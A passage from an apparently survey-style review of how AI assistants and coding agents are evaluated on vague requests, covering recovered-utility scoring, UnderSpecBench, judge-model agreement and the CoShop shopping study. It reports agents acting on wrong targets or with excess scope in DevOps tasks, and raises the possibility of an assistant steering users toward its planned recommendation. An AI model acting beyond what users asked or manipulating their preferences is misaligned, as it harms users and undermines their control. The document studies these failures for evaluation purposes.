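| Tuesday's meeting moves to 4 pm | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tuesday's meeting moves to 4 pm and becomes shorter | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If distance is the only signal, doing nothing scores best. The loose check gets the assistant to act, but can't distinguish the two days. Only the strict check scores Tuesday higher, because it uses the specification, the only record of which day this user meant.

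Distance from the original calendar is still useful because it separates the last two rows. The user never said that the meeting should stay the same length, and whoever wrote the specification may not have thought of it either. Penalising unnecessary changes covers many such expectations without anyone having to list them. The penalty can't identify the changes the user wants, such as the new time, so the specification has to include them.

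Similarity to the request should have little or no weight here, because the request fits both meetings. Similarity to a reference text adds little once the check verifies the day and time, and it could penalise a clear confirmation for being worded differently from the reference.

A clarifying question changes nothing in the calendar, so it would get a reward of 0 if the developer scored it immediately. As with double-turn labels, the developer should score the calendar after the assistant has acted on the user's answer.

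## Measuring whether the output is what the user meant

The strict check on the calendar worked because the developer had a record of which meeting the user wanted to move and to what time. With such a record, a developer can score the details or effects of an output directly and ignore its wording. Getting the record is the hard part. Some researchers hide part of a complete description, some fix the correct action in advance, and others rely on what people say they prefer.

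### Counting recovered details

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator. The researchers start with a person's long description of a photograph. A language model splits it into single details, gives each one an importance weight between 0 and 1, and writes a yes-or-no check for it, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers then hide 1 to 15 details, more often the important ones, and a model rewrites the rest as a short request. Sun and colleagues made precise prompts vague in a similar way, but here the researchers also keep a list of the hidden details.

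The assistant sees only the short request. It can question a simulated user, which has the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a final description y, and a judge model applies the check for each hidden detail. The *recovered utility* is

u_rec(y) = Σ_i w_i · χ_i(y) / Σ_i w_i

Both sums run over the hidden details. Detail i has weight w_i, and χ_i(y) is 1 if y passes the check for detail i and 0 otherwise.

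Suppose the hidden specification is "Move Tuesday's 2 pm meeting with Dana to 4 pm and don't email Dana". The request leaves out the day (weight 1), the new time (0.6) and the instruction not to email Dana (0.4). The table shows scores for four statements that the assistant might produce.

| Final statement | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Move my meeting with Dana to later" | 0 | 0 |
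| "Move Thursday's meeting with Dana to 4 pm without emailing Dana" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Move Tuesday's meeting with Dana to 4 pm" | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "Dana's Tuesday slot goes to 4 pm, no email" | 1 | 1 |

The paraphrase in the last row loses no credit, and the vague statement in the first row, which repeats the request, gets none. But the statement with the wrong day still earns 0.67 with equal weights. M R and colleagues report the equal-weight version because the two versions correlated at 0.985 or above and ranked all their test conditions identically. This agreement is reassuring for photographs, where a single detail usually doesn't matter much. For an action like moving a meeting, it would be safer to require every important detail.

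The formula also never subtracts points. An assistant that recovers all three details keeps its perfect score even if it also invites a stranger to the meeting or drops a detail the user stated. Dropped details go unpenalised because the researchers assume that the assistant preserves everything the user stated.

### Did the gain come from asking?

M R and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, using recovered utility as the reward. The model held 32 conversations about each request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If the model can guess a detail without asking, most of the 32 conversations recover it, so that detail has little effect on which ones training favours. To use DPO instead, a developer could rank the conversations by the same score and train on pairs, much as CollabLLM did.

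The table shows the share of hidden details recovered on 78 new photographs. When questions were allowed, the assistant could ask as many as there were hidden details.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| With questions | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The top row is a control for whether training taught the model what photographs usually contain. Without asking questions, the model guessed no more hidden details after training than before, so the gain came from the conversation. Asking questions added 13 percentage points before training and 65 afterwards.

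This doesn't quite show that the model learned to pick better questions. Its questions grew by 22–37 words and the answers by 7–10 words, so one question may have covered several details. In the tests where the model decided how many questions to ask, training raised recovery by 45–58 points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final description, the gain was 6–17 points. The adjustment probably overcorrects, since a good question often gets a longer answer, but much of the gain seems to come from getting more information per exchange.

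The trained model was less good at choosing when to stop asking questions. When it had that choice, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7–13 points less than when it had to ask one question per hidden detail. When the simulated user could lose patience and stop answering, the model recovered 69.1%. A version trained with impatient users did no better in that test, at 65.9%.

### Recovered utility and cosine similarity

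The same study used embedding cosine to measure how much closer the assistant's description came to the complete one, and did the same for the generated images. In the simulated tests, the trained model's gains exceeded the untrained model's by 0.040–0.195, depending on the comparison. Training therefore improved both cosine similarity and recovered utility, but recovered utility is much easier to interpret. A score of 78.2% means that the description now includes about four in five hidden details, while a cosine gain of 0.04 could come from one important detail or several small ones, or partly from a change in style.

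M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered test with 76 people. Each participant tried to reproduce six photographs, three with each version of the assistant. They wrote their own request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They could look at the photograph throughout.

| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine gain, final text and full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
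| Cosine gain, generated image and photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, though they read and wrote more. The assistants did not differ significantly when people answered no questions or only one, which again suggests that the improvement came from the conversation.

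Cosine similarity is more justified here than in most studies that use it, because the reference is the picture the participant was trying to reproduce. But it gave an odd result with both assistants, scoring the final text as less similar to the photograph than the participant's first request. The researchers suspect that this comparison between text and image is sensitive to how long and specific the text is.

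They didn't report recovered utility for these participants because nobody had hidden a known set of details. They could have had the judge check whether each detail of the full description appeared in the participant's request and whether it appeared in the final text. The difference between the two counts would have shown how many details a cosine gain of 0.035 represents.

The study also didn't measure whether people were more satisfied. The task was easier to specify than most, since participants had the answer in front of them. Their first requests had a median of 74 words, compared with seven in "Push my meeting with Dana to later".

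### Checking what an agent changed

An assistant's final description can be right even if the assistant then edits the wrong calendar entry. For agents that act, a developer can instead compare the state of the system before and after the agent's actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Each task is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. A typical task is to delete old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository.

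The researchers vary each instruction in how clearly it states the action (four levels), how precisely it names the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared, live systems (two levels). This gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 in total. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so the wording has to explain any systematic difference in behaviour. A program then scores each run without a judge model:

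- *Safe success*: the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.
- *Wrong target*: it changed something other than the intended object.
- *Excess scope*: it went further than the task required, for instance by using too broad a command.

In the Dana case, moving Thursday's meeting would be a wrong target, while moving Tuesday's meeting and emailing everyone invited would be excess scope. A test that checked only whether Tuesday's meeting now starts at 4 pm would count the second as a success.

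The table gives the share of all runs for five combinations of an agent program and a model. A run can have both a wrong target and excess scope.

| Program and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either violation | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
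| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A developer who looked only at successes would have picked the agent with the most violations.

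The abstract says that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated a boundary, but those are shares of the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27.0–46.3% did. (The paper also reports how often agents left the task undone. By its printed definition, that rate, safe successes and violations should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115–121%, so that rate must follow some other definition.)

How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. If several objects fit and nothing distinguishes them, even an agent that is good at inferring targets will often choose wrongly, and its mistake is to act at all. The low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were bad at inferring the target.

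Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). The models are small or older, so current ones may do better.

Excess scope was most common in tasks that change shared settings of running systems, such as how traffic reaches a server. The rate was 60–77% in those tasks, compared with 14–38% in the other kinds of task. A calendar that automatically emails everyone after each change poses a milder form of this problem, because an agent can choose the right meeting and still affect more people than the user intended.

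Scoring by effects requires an environment the developer can reset and a correct action written down in advance. UnderSpecBench allows one correct action per task, so it may penalise a sensible alternative. It also gives no reward for a good question. Asking ends the run, so the benchmark can't measure whether the question was useful, which would require someone to answer it. An agent that always asked would have no violations and no successes.

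### Scoring the conversation

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a simulated user with a very limited vocabulary. For each reading of a request, they write down the smallest set of preferences that distinguishes it from the others. For one reading of the Dana request, the set could be "Tuesday", "4 pm" and "no email".

If the assistant offers a solution that violates some of these preferences, the simulated user states the violated ones. If the assistant asks about one of the preferences, the simulated user states it. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when a solution satisfies all the preferences, or after ten turns.

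The researchers count three things that would annoy a real user: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question costs less at the start, when the assistant knows little. Its cost is

1 / I^(1 − r/n)

where I is the number of readings, n is the number of preferences and r is how many of them the assistant already has right or has been told. With the 24 readings of the Dana request and three preferences, an irrelevant question costs 0.04 at the start, 0.35 when two preferences are settled, and 1 when all three are. A conversation with none of these problems is *clean*.

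They tested GPT-5.4 with three prompts on AmbigQA, the set of ambiguous search questions also used to test double-turn preferences. The third prompt came from reviewing earlier conversations for recurring mistakes, so it did not require training the model.

| Prompt | Final answer correct | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
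| No advice on ambiguity | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Revised after reviewing mistakes | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The final answers are about equally accurate, but the conversations are very different. If an assistant moves Thursday's meeting, is told the user meant Tuesday, and then fixes its mistake, the calendar ends up correct, so a score based on the final state doesn't count the trouble the assistant caused. Telling the model to ask clarifying questions reduced wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but the user then had to answer nearly two repeated questions per conversation.

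GPT-5.4's clean rate of 31.8% is about as high as a model can score on this test without asking for clarification. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 simulated users, one for each reading. A model that answers immediately with a single reading can satisfy at most one of those users per question, or 31.3% overall. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been interpreting the questions as well as anyone could. A model can score well above that limit, as it did with the revised prompt, only by asking for clarification. By this standard, the revised prompt did less well on the other two datasets. It reached 44.8% on database questions, where the limit without clarification was 42.4%, and 32.0% on chart requests, where the limit was 33.2%.

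The limited vocabulary makes the results easier to reproduce. With an ordinary simulated user, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user and 45% when a smaller model, Phi-4, did. With the restricted user, it was 62% with either model. When GPT-5 played the user, a judge model found that the ordinary simulated user accepted solutions that violated its preferences in 5.3% of conversations, compared with 1.0% for the restricted one. So when researchers evaluate or train an assistant with a simulated user, part of the improvement they measure may depend on which model plays the user.

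The method is less suitable for assistants that list several readings with an answer for each. Dutta and colleagues treat each listed answer as a separate assumption, so a short list that lets the user choose at a glance would look like several wrong guesses. They also acknowledge that someone has to decide which preferences belong in the set when a request has endless possible readings.

The number of questions an assistant asks is not a good measure on its own. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, GPT-5.4 asked the user something in every task, usually almost immediately. Agents that asked early did no better on hidden requirements than those that searched first and seldom asked. *π-Bench* (2026) keeps a more useful record, in which its simulated user marks each hidden intent as completed, inferred or provided. This helps to separate details the assistant worked out from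 those the user had to provide.

### Checklists for open-ended answers

Advice and essays can't be checked the way a calendar change or a database result can, so evaluators often turn the requirements for a good answer into a checklist and have a judge model mark each item. How useful the checklist is depends on where its items come from, because they have to express what the user wanted.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses 653 real questions with pictures from Korean online forums. A model turned a human answer to each question into one to five checks, and seven annotators corrected the checks. The researchers favoured answers that the asker had accepted or that had attracted a lot of attention. Acceptance is unusually good evidence of intent, and better evidence than popularity, because the asker knew what they meant.

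Even an accepted answer shows only one way to satisfy the user. One user whose dog had torn off a piece of wood-grain baseboard asked where to buy the same type. The check for this question requires the reply to recommend searching for the part by name and buying it online. A reply that named a good local shop would fail, although the user might have liked it just as much.

Choi and colleagues also rewrote each question to state what it had left out. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. The researchers attribute a substantial part of the difficulty to underspecification, but some rewrites also identify what is in the picture. For example, a question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one about a particular quest in the game Genshin Impact. Some of the gain may therefore come from help with recognising what the picture shows, rather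 than from a clearer statement of what the user wanted.

A checklist that a model writes from scratch can be much too strict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares two checklists on reports known to be correct or flawed. Six checks written by hand passed 95.8% of the correct reports, and twelve generated by a model passed 4.2%. Both checklists rejected every flawed report. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required content that the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. On a larger set of reports, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. This strictness is a serious problem for vague requests, because the model that writes the checklist has to guess the missing requirements, as does the model it assesses.

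People also disagree about what a request implies. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on requirements that users expect but don't state. For example, if someone turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, the phone may still need to let emergency contacts through. Many users would welcome that exception, but some want silence. *TestJack* (2026) audits tests for coding agents. If a prompt leaves it unclear whether some behaviour is required, *TestJack* treats this as a fault in the prompt and doesn't count the missing behaviour against the agent.

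### Judge models and agreement

A judge model with no checklist has to guess who the user is as well as assess the answer. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving the judge more information by adding invented context, written as questions and answers, to 1,881 vague queries. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure.

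With context, judge models agreed with each other 3–11 percentage points more often. People agreed with each other 3–9 points more often, but the increase was significant for only one of the three pairs of models they compared. Both judge models and people also gave fewer reasons based on style.

The context sometimes reversed the result. Without it, judge models preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When the judges saw the context but the two models hadn't, GPT-4o won by 54% to 46%. Among human evaluators, GPT-4o's share barely changed in the same comparison, from 40% to 41%. The models are old, but the experiment suggests that a judge model's verdict on a vague request can depend heavily on the information it is given about the user, and that judge models and people may respond differently to the same context. The context was also invented, so the higher agreement doesn't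 show what the person who wrote the query meant.

Judges can also come to agree more with each other without becoming more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judge models score texts with a rubric and found the parts on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote those parts. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. The rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement for medical conversations or small talk.

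In the Dana request, for example, a developer could add "assume the next meeting" to the judge's instructions. Every judge will then prefer the reply about Tuesday, and their perfect agreement will hide that they are wrong about the 40% of users who mean Thursday.

### Which output people choose

Evaluators can avoid guessing the user's intent by letting users choose between answers to their own prompts, as on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked which automatic tests best predict those choices for programming.

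They added up to five instructions to existing programming problems, drawn from a list of 30 such as keeping lines under a certain length or limiting the branches in a function. A program can check each one. For 31 models, they measured how often the code worked and how often it followed an added instruction, then combined the two:

score = α · (instructions followed) + (1 − α) · (code that works)

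They compared this score with the models' ratings from over 800,000 votes on LMArena. For practical programming tasks, the correlation with the ratings was highest at α = 0.4, and the rank correlation was highest at α = 0.7. On these tasks, the rank correlation was more than 0.1 higher for instruction following alone than for working code alone. For competition problems, working code was the better predictor.

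The best mixture can never do worse than either part alone, since α = 0 and α = 1 are among the options, so finding a better mixture isn't surprising in itself. The clear margin that Zhong and colleagues report in every case is more informative, but they chose α on the same 31 models they used to measure the correlation.

This is evidence that programmers want more than code that passes the tests. It is weaker evidence about vague requests, because the added instructions are explicit. A model can follow "keep lines under 79 characters" perfectly and still be bad at noticing that a user wants the rest of the file left alone. The correlation is also between averages for whole models, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular piece of code was what a particular user meant.

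A choice between two answers is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because both may have missed what the user meant. The person choosing may also overlook an error. For example, someone comparing two replies to a request to move a meeting may pick the friendlier confirmation without checking which meeting was moved.

### What if the user hasn't decided?

Using a hidden specification assumes there is something definite to recover. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this is often unrealistic. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects where they can walk safely. They can't answer a question about tread depth until someone explains it.

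Features differ in what a person needs before forming a preference about them. A question is enough for price or size, but many people need to see examples of something like a neckline, and they may need an explanation to choose between two similar fabrics. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

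Saracay and colleagues built CoShop to test agents with a simulated user that can state a preference about a feature only after the agent has brought up that feature in a suitable way. The target is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user picks one of five recommendations, using only the preferences it has formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but after a conversation, the simulated user picked the target only 27.6% of the time.

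Vague requests explain only part of that drop. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when the simulated user could answer any question, but 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but didn't explain technical features. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

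If this is right, recovered utility sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the Dana user has never thought about whether to tell Dana, but the specification includes "no email". The score then penalises an assistant that sends a polite note, even if the user would be happy with it. It also favours asking about everything, since the simulated user always has an answer.

CoShop also uses a hidden specification. The simulated user has a target item from the start, and the agent succeeds only if the user chooses it. Saracay and colleagues reject only the assumption that users can report all their preferences on request. A developer can therefore keep the specification for scoring but limit what the simulated user can say. In the calendar case, the simulated user might answer a question about the email only after the assistant has explained that Dana will otherwise get an automatic notice.

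A specification can also cover only some of the details. Dutta and colleagues include only the preferences that a user cares about and accept any reasonable assumption about the rest. For Dana, the specification could be "Tuesday, any time from 4 to 5 pm", with no entry for the email. *EComAgentBench* gives some support for this approach. Its judge can accept products other than the intended one, and when the researchers re-examined all 161 such acceptances for one model, they found no genuine errors.

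These replies seem good enough for many practical requests. The user almost certainly knows which of the two meetings they mean, and someone who asks an agent to delete a branch usually has a particular branch in mind. It is fair to test whether the agent chose that branch, even if the user hasn't decided other details.

These measures work less well when the conversation itself creates the preference. In the sweater study, any written answer counted as a preference, so the 85% doesn't show that people would have reached the same view after seeing different sweaters. An assistant could score well by steering users towards whatever it had already planned to recommend. Comparing the output with a specification written before the conversation isn't a fair test in such a case, and a satisfied answer at the end may only show that the assistant was persuasive. Researchers could test for this by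 showing similar users different examples and checking whether they end up wanting different things. They could also ask the users again a few weeks later whether they are still happy with what they chose.
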